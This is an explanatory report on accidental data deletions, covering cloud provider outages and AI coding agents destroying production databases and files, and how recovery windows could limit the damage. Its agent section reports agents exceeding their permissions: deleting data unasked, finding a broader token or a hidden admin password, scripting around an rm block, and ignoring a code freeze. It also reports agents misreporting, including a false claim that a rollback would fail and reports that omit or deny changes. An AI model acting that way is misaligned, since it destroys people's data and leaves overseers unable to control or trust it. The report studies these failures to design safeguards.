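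Zalando had sped up its deletions to save money. Its deletion process later deleted records in the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the network address for a name. Customers couldn't reach the shop, and most of the staff trying to fix it couldn't reach their AWS accounts or internal tools. The deletion process then happened to run into an error, which limited the damage, and Zalando restored service within a few hours.

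### Deleting the wrong kind of object

On May 24, 2023, a clean-up job deleted 17 production databases in the South Brazil region of Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams. The job runs every day to delete old database snapshots, which Azure DevOps engineers take to investigate problems.

Data Center Dynamics quotes Microsoft as explaining that, during a large code upgrade, someone had replaced the instruction to delete a database with one to delete the server that hosts it. Deleting the server also deleted every database on it. Atlassian's script had similarly deleted whole sites instead of one app on each.

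Microsoft had run the new code internally without trouble, because no snapshot there was old enough for the job to delete. A bug in any deletion job can go unnoticed until the first item expires. To test a job with a 30-day window, a team needs test data that is at least 30 days old or a way to simulate the date.

Microsoft knew about the problem within 20 minutes and lost no data, but the outage lasted more than 10 hours. The DevOps team couldn't restore the server on its own, so the Azure SQL team did it, which took about an hour (WinBuzzer, 2023). Techzine's *Typo caused hours-long Microsoft Azure DevOps outage* notes that the databases also had different backup settings, and copying some of them to another region added several hours. After that, the web servers repeatedly became overloaded as traffic returned.

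Microsoft has since added a recovery window for deleted database servers. Microsoft's *Restore-AzSqlServer* documents a command, still in public preview, that lets customers restore a server during its soft-deletion period. The command would have shortened the database recovery, though perhaps not the trouble with the web servers.

### A lost connection mistaken for a decision

In January 2019, an automated process deleted Azure SQL databases after a network fault prevented them from connecting to Key Vault, which held their encryption keys. According to Microsoft's explanation, reproduced in BornCity's *Azure Active Directory outage & RCA for Azure Cloud hicups* (2019), the system treated the lost connection as a revoked key. Customers may remove a key deliberately to make their data inaccessible, and the process couldn't distinguish that decision from a network fault.

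The Register's *Forget snowmageddon, it's dropageddon in Azure SQL world* quotes Microsoft's guidance from the time, which warned that if a firewall cut a database off from its key vault, the database would be dropped within 24 hours. After restoring the databases, Microsoft asked customers to decide whether the few minutes of lost transactions mattered to their businesses. It also waived usage charges for two to three months.

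Some customers would have had trouble finding out what was happening. For part of the outage, Azure's alerts did not go out, and customers may have been unable to sign in to the dashboard where Microsoft posts its notices.

Azure SQL now makes a database inaccessible when it loses its key. Microsoft's *Azure SQL transparent data encryption with customer-managed key* says that after a network fault, the service waits 24 hours before trying to do this, and that the database comes back online automatically. The 2019 outage lasted about three hours, so it would normally have ended well before the service tried to make any database inaccessible.

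If Key Vault is reachable but refuses access, the database becomes inaccessible after 30 minutes. An owner who restores access after that loses some of the database's settings, including its point-in-time restore history. Azure SQL still doesn't directly notify owners that a database has lost its key, so Microsoft advises them to set up their own monitoring.

### Checks that went out of date

When users deleted tracks from Google Music, which stored and played their songs, a series of automated jobs destroyed the data to comply with Google's privacy policy. As the service grew, engineers rebuilt this pipeline to work faster. The new pipeline first ran on February 6, 2012, and removed information about the tracks. Nothing seemed wrong, so the engineers let the next stage remove the audio.

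On March 6, a user complained that the player was skipping tracks. An engineer found that the pipeline had removed a track's link to its audio file. By March 8, Google knew that the pipeline had wrongly removed about 600,000 such links, affecting 21,000 users.

The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when steps run in the wrong order. Google gives the example of two stages scheduled three hours apart, where the second needs the first to have finished. As the data grows, the first stage takes longer, and eventually the second sometimes runs on out-of-date information. At Google Music, changes to speed up deletion had already made such errors more likely, and the rebuild increased the risk further.

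Google had tape backups of 436,223 of the tracks. Trucks brought in thousands of tapes from storage sites, and Google restored those tracks in just under seven days. The pipeline had deleted about 161,000 others before Google could back them up. Most were purchased or promotional songs that Google could copy again from its store. To recover the rest, Google had its Music software on users' devices upload the files again, which took more than a week.

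A 30-day recovery window starting with the first run would have begun to close on March 7, the day before Google knew the extent of the damage. A 60-day window would have left about a month to restore the tracks.

An out-of-date check also contributed to a major AWS outage in October 2025. Several programs manage the DNS records for DynamoDB, an AWS database service. One writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic, and three others put the plans into effect. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), the deletion happened as follows:

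1. One of the three programs checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into long delays.
2. A second program put a much newer plan into effect and started a clean-up of old plans.
3. The delayed program, relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age, even though it was now in use.

On the night of October 19, 2025, an automated cleanup process in AWS's Northern Virginia region deleted an old DNS plan that was still in use. The deletion removed every network address for DynamoDB's main endpoint in the region. Connections to DynamoDB failed for almost three hours, and problems in other AWS services continued into the next afternoon. A recovery window for old plans might have sped up the repair, but it wouldn't have prevented the outage.

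### What a safer deletion system needs

Google Cloud sent deletion notices only when a customer had requested the deletion. A safer system would check every resource with a deletion date and warn its owner well in advance, whoever set the date. It should also be able to reach the owner when the provider's alerts and dashboard are down.

Some people will miss or ignore a message. Zalando now blocks an account's network traffic and disconnects its DNS records for a week before decommissioning the account. Ocytko and Roccia call this a "scream test", because anyone who still depends on the account will complain. A similar suspension would still have caused an outage at UniSuper, but Google could have ended the outage by lifting the block instead of rebuilding the private cloud.

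A deletion system should check again immediately before destroying data, because circumstances can change during the recovery window and make the original check less reliable. Suppose the online shop schedules an old database for deletion in 30 days, and it stays usable in the meantime. On day 20, a colleague starts using it for a sales report. The deletion will now do harm, even though the request was reasonable when the shop made it.

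The job should therefore check again that the item is the right kind, is still awaiting deletion and is not in use. It should stop if a value is missing or another service doesn't respond. The AWS outage shows that even a check at the start of a run can be too early. Ideally, the check and the deletion would be a single step that no other program can interrupt.

Cloudflare plans to detect and automatically stop changes that are too fast or too broad. For example, a rule could stop any run that tries to delete more than 1% of customer prefixes (43 of the 4,306). That rule would have stopped the faulty task before it deleted anything.

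Google suggests an alert when total deletions across all users reach an extreme level, such as 10 times the 95th percentile. If a shop deletes no more than 200 photos on 95% of days, the alert would go off at 2,000 deletions a day. A fault that deleted 1,500 a day would not trigger it. The alert might also have missed a fault in Google Music's deletion pipeline, because that pipeline routinely deleted very large numbers of tracks.

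A bulk deletion limit needs to count everything a request will remove, because a single request can delete many resources, as when one at Azure DevOps deleted 17 databases. No bulk limit would have helped UniSuper, because the system deleted only one private cloud.

A trash folder could not have saved the Google Music tracks, because their owners hadn't deleted them. Deletions the provider starts need their own recovery window, such as the one Facebook's restoration logs provide. This kind of window can fit within a privacy policy. Facebook allows up to 90 days for most deletions to finish and up to 90 more for the data to remain in backups, according to Cohn-Gordon and colleagues.

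Data needs copies that the deletion job cannot delete. The job could delete UniSuper's copies in its second zone, but not its backups. After the Azure DevOps outage, Microsoft decided to create snapshots on different servers from the production databases, so that deleting a snapshot's server would no longer destroy the databases. It also began adding locks to important resources. Even a good backup system can leave new data unprotected for a time, as happened with the Google Music tracks that Google hadn't yet backed up.

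The table gives a rough judgment of whether three of these safeguards would have prevented each incident or greatly reduced the damage.

| Incident | Advance notice to the owner | Check immediately before destruction | Limit on bulk deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniSuper, 2024 | Yes | Yes, if it looked for recent use | No |
| Cloudflare, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zalando, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
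| Azure DevOps, 2023 | Only if it listed the production databases | Yes | Only if it counted the databases on the server |
| Azure SQL, 2019 | Only if it arrived during the outage | Yes | Possibly |
| Google Music, 2012 | Possibly | Yes, with up-to-date information | Unclear |
| AWS, 2025 | No | Yes | No |

### Whether more machinery means more failures

These safeguards require more software, which can have its own bugs. Cloudflare wrote its clean-up task as part of a program to make its network more reliable by replacing risky manual changes. A recovery window also needs a job to purge data when the window closes, and that job needs permanent permission to destroy data. An organization could reasonably worry that the job will do more harm than the mistakes the window is meant to correct.

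Providers would need much of this machinery anyway, because they have to delete data to protect privacy and control costs. Hochstein calls clean-up inherently dangerous but points out that leaving old things in place is also risky. Without one carefully designed deletion system, a large service often ends up with many separate pieces of deletion code, written by people who rarely think about deletion.

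Facebook's experience supports using a central deletion system. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues found that Instagram developers had handled deletion for only 14 of 70 new types of link between pieces of data when they didn't yet have to specify how to delete them. In a separate sample, where the system required a deletion rule, developers chose the right one in 326 of 334 cases.

Facebook's developers face this choice about a hundred times a day, so an error rate of 2.4% would mean two or three mistakes a day. The system also looks for such mistakes automatically. In tests, it worked out the right rule for about three-quarters of link types, and its suggestions were correct 95% of the time. These results come from the people who built the system. They worked at a company that could afford to build it, so a smaller organization might not do as well.

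A purge job is also much less dangerous if it can destroy only items already marked as deleted, which is how Azure Key Vault's purge permission works. The worst such a job could do is end some recovery windows early. Cloudflare already kept a separate table of prefixes awaiting deletion. If its clean-up task had been able to delete only the prefixes in that table, the faulty list would have caused thousands of failed requests but no outage.

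Restricting the purge job doesn't help if another program marks the wrong items as deleted. But those items would still go through the full recovery window, so their owners would have time to get them back.

Organizations can also automate fewer deletions. Zalando now manually removes resources that cost little to keep but would cause serious harm if deleted by mistake. It monitors each account's costs over the previous seven days, and staff consider removing resources when the total passes a threshold. Zalando accepts that this is slower, but manual deletion would be impractical for a service such as Google Music, which has to delete huge numbers of files on time.

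## Deletions carried out by AI agents

AI agents deleted several production databases in 2025 and 2026, as well as lecture notes, emails and project files. The owners of the databases recovered most of their data. In the two cases with the fullest public accounts, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the agent deleted the data using a method that had no recovery window, and the provider restored it from copies the customer couldn't access.

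### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database on a storage volume at Railway, a cloud hosting company. According to its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the deletion happened as follows:

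1. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tries out changes. The agent was part of Cursor, a coding tool, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave permission to delete volumes.
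4. The agent sent one API request with this token, and Railway deleted the production volume. This took nine seconds.

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also dates the deletion to April 24, but 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) dates it to Saturday, April 25, the day Crane wrote his post.

Crane had given the agent written safety rules. When he asked it to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed the request would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. A model's explanation may not accurately describe what caused its behavior, but the rules didn't prevent the deletion.

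At the time of the incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from the dashboard, but deletions made through the API were immediate and irreversible, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident. A reply for Railway in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum, adds that the dashboard had worked this way for some time.

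Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within 10 minutes of the deletion. If the API had offered the same 48-hour recovery window as the dashboard, Crane could have reversed the deletion that afternoon. A company that took longer to notice might still have missed the window, because 48 hours from a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon.

### Two accounts of the backups

Crane says the deletion also wiped PocketOS's backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the database. He restored the most recent backup he could use, which was three months old, but the next morning people arrived to collect rental cars and PocketOS's customers had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it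 could recover the rest of the data.

Abdelwahab says the API request set off a cascading delete that made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site, whether or not the customer has set up backups.

The two accounts differ on whether the backups still existed, but in both, Crane could not restore them himself. Railway doesn't say explicitly which copy it used, but Abdelwahab's emphasis on the off-site disaster backups suggests the data came from those. It did not come from a recovery window, since the API didn't have one.

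Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. According to 6abc, he and Cooper both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days by then, so most of the delay came before the restore began. Crane's first post quotes a reply from Cooper, which shows that Cooper knew about the deletion for at least part of that time. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the restored data was apparently complete.

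Railway then extended the 48-hour recovery window to deletions through its API and began delaying the deletion of backups too. Railway still warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and recommends keeping separate exported copies.

Crane and Railway also disagree about whether a token's access could be limited. Crane says it couldn't. Abdelwahab says PocketOS's token had the broadest of several available scopes, but admits that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower scopes he describes limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. A token limited to staging should have been unable to delete the production volume, but one meant for production domains might still have been able to.

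### DataTalks.Club and an approved command

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, its founder, Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, destroyed the course platform on the night of February 26, 2026.

Grigorev wanted to host a second website on AWS. Claude Code recommended a separate Terraform setup for it, but he added the site to the course platform's setup, which he thought would save $5 to $10 a month. He was using a new computer and had left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to build all of it again.

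In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview about the incident, Grigorev says the plan listed about a hundred new resources, when he expected five or six. He had set Claude Code to run commands without asking permission, so it had already begun creating them when he stopped it.

Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the nearly empty state file with one that listed the real production systems. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then suggested running `terraform destroy` because it would be simpler than deleting the duplicates individually. He agreed, believing the command would affect only the duplicates.

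The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers. Grigorev noticed the problem when the course website stopped loading. He expected only a short outage, because AWS backed up the database at 2 a.m. every night. But the automated backups had disappeared from his account along with the database, as they do by default when a customer deletes an RDS database through the API.

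His support plan didn't let him report a technical problem, so around midnight he upgraded to one that added about 10% to his AWS bill. By about 12:30 a.m., AWS had confirmed that it still had a snapshot he couldn't see, an example of lazy deletion. AWS staff took most of the next day to make the snapshot available, and the platform was running again at about 10 p.m., roughly 24 hours after the deletion.

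Grigorev says everything came back, including a table with 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. If the snapshot was the one from 2 a.m., it would have lacked any work students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion, but he doesn't mention such a loss.

Grigorev blames himself rather than the agent. He has since added several protections:

- deletion protection, both in Terraform and on the AWS database;
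- nightly backups in S3, independent of the database and of Terraform, with versioning on;
- a daily test that restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it;
- a shared Terraform state file in S3 instead of a copy on one computer;
- a separate Terraform project for the new website;
- a rule that he reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

The deletion protection flag would have prevented AWS from deleting the database, even though Grigorev had approved the command. S3 versioning is the measure on his list closest to a recovery window.

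### Replit's rollback

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent on Replit, a platform for creating and hosting software. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything, but the agent deleted the application's production database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him a rollback wouldn't work.

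The agent was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data. He wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already explained how to return an application to an earlier checkpoint and reverse any database changes made since then. Lemkin posted about the deletion and the successful rollback on the same day, July 18.

Unlike soft deletion, Replit's rollback returns the whole development environment to an earlier state and discards all later work. But customers can use it without waiting for the provider's staff, so it is closer to a recovery window than the copies that saved PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. Customers also have to know about it, and if Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

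Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said a deletion like this "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan changes without making them.

### Files, emails and a reset database

The clearest case of a storage provider's ordinary recovery feature reversing an agent's deletion is that of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. On November 4, 2026, he asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he returned from lunch to find that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. He restored them from Dropbox's version history. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally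 deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, published two days after the deletion, also says that he recovered the files through Dropbox.

Baude could recover the files regardless of how Claude had deleted them from his computer, because Dropbox keeps earlier versions on its own servers. Recovery would have been less certain if Claude had also had access to his Dropbox account and permission to delete files permanently.

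In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 erased a production database without sending a delete request to the hosting provider. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (*"The database is destroyed. I am to blame"*), describes a developer who had connected the agent directly to a database at Supabase, a hosting service. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma does this in a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database instead, so Prisma emptied that one.

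Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated instructions. Two tables disappeared because the instructions didn't include them. A recovery window for deleted databases would not have helped, because the database still existed and only its contents were gone. The agent stopped and reported the damage within minutes. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild part of the site.

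Other agents deleted files on people's own computers. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. According to Cross, the developer had told it to change only a test copy, but a Windows feature that makes one folder appear inside another led it to the originals. The agent reportedly also deleted the project's local version history. Nobody has independently verified this account.

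*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines nine reported agent incidents, including two more deletions. In one, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol incorrectly filled in the location of the user's home folder and then ran `rm -rf` on the folder. This command deletes files directly, while deleting a file with the mouse normally sends it to the trash. As at Railway, the agent used a deletion method that had no recovery window, although the method people usually use had one.

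In the other incident, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to the safety director of Meta's superintelligence group, although she had told it to wait for her approval. She believes it lost this instruction when it summarized a long conversation to save space.

An agent's role in a deletion in Sweden is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites a newspaper report that an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season of the competition show *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

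### The cases compared

| Case | Route the agent took | Recovery window on that route | How the owner noticed | What restored the data | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Access to the production database | No, but the platform offered a rollback | Not reported | The platform's rollback | Probably within a day |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Terraform | None | The website stopped loading | A snapshot that AWS still held | About 24 hours |
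| PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway's API | None, though the dashboard had 48 hours | Not reported, but within 10 minutes | Railway's own copies | About 2 days |
| Supabase database, July 2026 | Prisma | None reported | The agent reported it | Backups and other sources, in part | Not reported |
| Project files, September 2026 | Files on a computer | None reported | Not reported, though the agent admitted it | Not reported | Not reported |
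| *The Challenge*, October 2026 (disputed) | Production server | None reported | Not reported | A new edit from raw footage | Not reported |
| Law professor's files, November 2026 | Files on a computer | Dropbox version history | Files were missing after lunch | Dropbox | 2 days at most |
| Home folder, 2026 | `rm -rf` command | None reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenClaw emails, 2026 | Email account | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

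### What publicized cases can show

Like the public reports of operator errors, these cases can't show how often agents delete data by mistake or how often recovery windows reverse the damage. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of incidents, vulnerabilities and demonstrations involving AI agents. In 92 of these, an AI system failed without any attacker provoking it, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry can't be used to calculate failure rates or measure how well protections work.

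*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who let their coding agents run commands without approval. Two of the agents deleted temporary tables from production systems. The developers had recently created the tables and planned to rebuild them, so the deletions did no harm and the company didn't treat them as security incidents.

Public summaries can also leave out a recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, says that Grigorev lost 2.5 years of data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mentions "significant data loss" but not the later restoration. A researcher who relied on these two entries would wrongly count both losses as permanent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* does mention that AWS reportedly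 restored Grigorev's snapshot.

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. The PocketOS case shows that a recovery window in the dashboard may not protect data from an agent that uses the API. The DataTalks.Club case shows that a person can approve a destructive command without understanding what it will delete.

The cases also suggest how long a window needs to be. Where the discovery time was reported, owners noticed the deletion within minutes or hours, so a 48-hour window would have been enough. But these cases mostly involved live systems or files in current use. If an agent deleted an old archive in 2026, its owner may not have noticed yet.

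### A controlled experiment

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, produced the mistakes experimentally, so their results do not depend on which incidents were publicized. They built an imaginary online shop in nine kinds of database and gave agents tasks in which they might delete the wrong data. One task told the agent that the disk was 95% full and asked it to free up space immediately. The main experiment had 9,468 trials and used small models that anyone can download, so the error rates may not apply to the larger models in the public incidents.

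After each trial, the researchers tried to undo the damage with whatever the database kept by default. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it deletes or empties a table, and in 432 trials with default settings it permanently lost none of the tracked data. The MySQL and SQLite databases each had permanent losses in 15% of trials.

These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. In more than half of the trials with losses, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Counting only the original data, losses ranged from zero on Cassandra to 11% on Valkey. The researchers also cleared MySQL's change log before each trial, which removed one possible way to recover the data. And they tested Cassandra's snapshots seconds after the mistake, so the result doesn't show whether the snapshots would still be there a week later.

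Kaya and colleagues also tested backups without any AI model. They ran a fixed set of mistakes, such as deleting tables or changing too many rows, on four databases. The minimum backup setups recommended by the databases' makers recovered all of the tracked data.

None of the public accounts above describes an agent turning off a deletion protection flag before deleting something. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it looked for a more powerful credential, and so did some agents in the experiment. The researchers had hidden an administrator's password in one of the shop's tables and given the agents limited permissions. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent found the password and used it, mostly after the database had rejected a request. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password.

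In the Rootly interview, Grigorev recalls a post about a developer who had blocked OpenAI's Codex agent from running `rm -rf`. According to the post, the agent wrote a Python script that deleted the files instead.

Owners can't count on the agent to tell them about a deletion. In at least one in five trials where an agent did damage, it left no usable description of what it had done, usually because it reached its step limit before writing a report. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write omitted or denied the change.

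## Whether recovery windows would make agents' deletions safe

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club could probably have reversed their agents' deletions themselves if the requests had gone through a recovery window. Abdelwahab draws the lesson from the PocketOS case that "destructive actions should have undo paths". A stronger version of this idea is that providers should put a compulsory window on every deletion, so that an agent's mistaken deletions are always recoverable. That conclusion needs five premises:

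1. Every route by which the agent can destroy data passes through the window.
2. The harmful act counts as a deletion.
3. The agent's credentials can't purge the data, shorten the window or lift the protection.
4. Someone notices the mistake before the window closes.
5. Restoring the data works, and is quick enough to be useful.

The data may be lost if any one of the five premises fails. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%.

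### Other routes to the same data

Railway has closed the gap in its API, but agents often have several ways to do the same thing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files on people's computers. In 77 of them, the rules on the agent's built-in tools failed because they didn't apply to terminal commands. For example, if the rules block the agent's delete tool, the agent can run `rm` instead. Blocking `rm` doesn't help much, because `unlink`, `find -delete` and a line of Python also delete files.

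Database tools have the same weakness. Sundarani (2026), writing for Prisma in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md*, explains that Prisma's command-line tool has been able to detect popular AI agents since August 2025. It blocks them from forcing a database reset until the user consents. But Sundarani points out that nothing stops an agent from running `DROP TABLE` through another program. The agent that emptied the Supabase database did so through Prisma, but without running the reset command.

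A provider can close these gaps for whole resources by building the recovery window into its API, which receives delete requests from every tool. Rows in a database and files on a laptop need protection in the database or the file system instead.

### Harm that isn't a deletion

Deletions are only part of the damage that agents do. Among the 207 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved writing to files, 39% involved deleting them and 17% involved leaking secrets. The harmful writes included replacing source code with placeholders and emptying files. A recovery window that covered only deletions would not have helped in more than half of these reports.

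Providers can extend recovery windows to many harmful writes. Google Cloud's soft deletion already covers overwritten files, and a database backup that can restore any recent state covers a bad migration (a change to the database's structure). Recovery windows can't undo leaks, such as the exposure of a password to an attacker.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) counts damage as irreversible when the agent's tools can't undo it, as with deletions and messages sent outside the company. It also counts some changes that the tools can reverse, such as when an agent reassigns customer service cases it was never supposed to touch. Someone can restore the old assignments, but the agent has still made an unauthorized decision about those cases.

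### How many agent actions are irreversible

The largest measurement, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's API. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and the company couldn't tell whether some of them were simulated.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, counted tools instead of actions. They labeled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and judged 115 (21.5%) irreversible. Among the 203 tools that change anything, the share was 57%. The labels are drafts, and when Sufi rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched them. Most of the other ratings were more severe.

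The two figures are compatible because agents spend much of their time reading files and running searches, and rarely use their most dangerous tools. Even at Anthropic's low rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones, although most of these might be intended, such as sending an email to a customer.

Neither study counts mistakes or shows how many of the irreversible actions were deletions. The share of irreversible actions also depends on the providers, since a change like Railway's makes the same request reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues more generally that an agent's tools determine how much of a task it can roll back, and that people can work this out before the task begins.

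### Keeping the purge right away from the agent

Agents on people's computers usually run with their owner's permissions, which are often enough to remove the protection. For example, the version-control program Git stores a project's history in an ordinary folder, and Zhong and colleagues note that an agent can delete that folder along with the project. Withholding a permission may not be enough if the agent can find a credential that grants it, as the PocketOS agent did.

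Sometimes the owner turns off the protection. In one report, a user turned off delete protection in the coding tool Cursor so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Purge protection is the strongest safeguard because it applies whatever credentials the agent finds, but it also restricts the owner. A less restrictive option is to reserve the right to purge for a separate identity and keep that identity's credentials out of the agent's reach.

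Two recent systems divide the rights in a similar way. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself. In *Aegis OS* (2026), agents can take snapshots and roll back their work without asking, but they need approval to make the work permanent.

This premise is probably the easiest of the five for a provider to satisfy, because the provider already checks permissions on every request. Customers would still have to avoid giving agents administrator credentials.

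### A deletion at five on a Friday

Suppose the online shop's agent deletes an archive of old sales records at 17:00 on Friday, and the provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours. The deletion becomes final at 17:00 on Sunday, 16 hours before the staff return at 09:00 on Monday.

If nobody checks for *G* hours and the recovery window lasts *W* hours, anything the agent deletes in the first *G* − *W* hours is permanently deleted before anyone looks. From 17:00 on Friday to 09:00 on Monday is 64 hours, so with a 48-hour window the shop would lose anything deleted in the first 16 hours, up to 09:00 on Saturday. The table gives this unprotected period for longer windows and absences.

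| Recovery window | Ordinary weekend (64 hours) | Three-day weekend (88 hours) | Ten-day closure (232 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours | 184 hours |
| 72 hours | None | 16 hours | 160 hours |
| 7 days | None | None | 64 hours |
| 14 days | None | None | None |

These figures assume that the deletion doesn't cause a visible failure. If the agent had deleted the `orders` database, the website would have gone down and a customer might have complained on Friday evening. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, because people can't report damage they haven't found.

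The agent is unlikely to alert anyone. Among the reports that describe its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, gave a false account in 11%, and recognized the harm and apologized in 21%.

The provider, however, can alert someone as soon as it accepts the deletion request. The alert should go to a person on call rather than the credential's owner, because the agent may be handling the owner's inbox. If an agent deleted 50 test databases a day and the provider sent an alert for each one, people would soon ignore them. The provider could instead send a daily summary for test systems and an immediate alert for production. The window should still be long enough to cover a weekend when nobody reads the alert.

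### Restoring without new damage

Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the harm with a known outcome was at least partly permanent. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% was easy to reverse. Better recovery features could make more of such harm easy to reverse, but undoing an action can also cause damage.

Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a small text file after a later edit had changed a different paragraph. Restoring a copy of the whole file from before the agent's edit also erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A second method compared the original, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits changed the same line instead, this method stopped without changing the file.

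The same problem occurred in a database. After an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it. Removing the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to its original state, but also destroyed the new row.

Soft deletion avoids much of this trouble. Nobody can edit a hidden database, so restoring it doesn't erase later changes to it. There can still be a conflict if the owner has built a replacement in the meantime. At PocketOS, for example, any bookings entered while the company ran on its old backup would have been only in that copy. A provider should restore the deleted resource beside its replacement and let the owner combine them.

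The outage before the restore matters too. A shop might lose some sales during an hour offline, but an hour could be too long for a hospital system even if every record is recovered.

### Research on undo for agents

Researchers have proposed undo features for agents since at least 2024, but they are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for undoing effects outside the agent's own memory, such as a payment or a deletion, were even rarer.

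Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for reviewing agents' actions afterward. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the action in advance. This approach works only if people can reverse a bad result or the agent's permissions limit the damage.

GoEX pairs each action with another that reverses it. The developer can supply these pairs, or a language model can suggest them. The software then records whether each suggestion worked, so that the model is wrong at most once. That may be acceptable for chat messages, but one failed undo is enough to lose a database. For databases, GoEX can also leave a change uncommitted until the user accepts it, which makes the undo reliable but slows the system down. Patil and colleagues don't report how often GoEX's undo succeeds.

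Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested undo in a system of agents that repair failing cloud services. Each attempted repair goes through four steps:

1. The system records the state of the service.
2. An agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. The system compares the severity of the problem before and after. Severity is a weighted sum, *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*, where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* is the number of broken service commitments and *L* is the number of unhealthy machines.
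4. If severity has risen or the service has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

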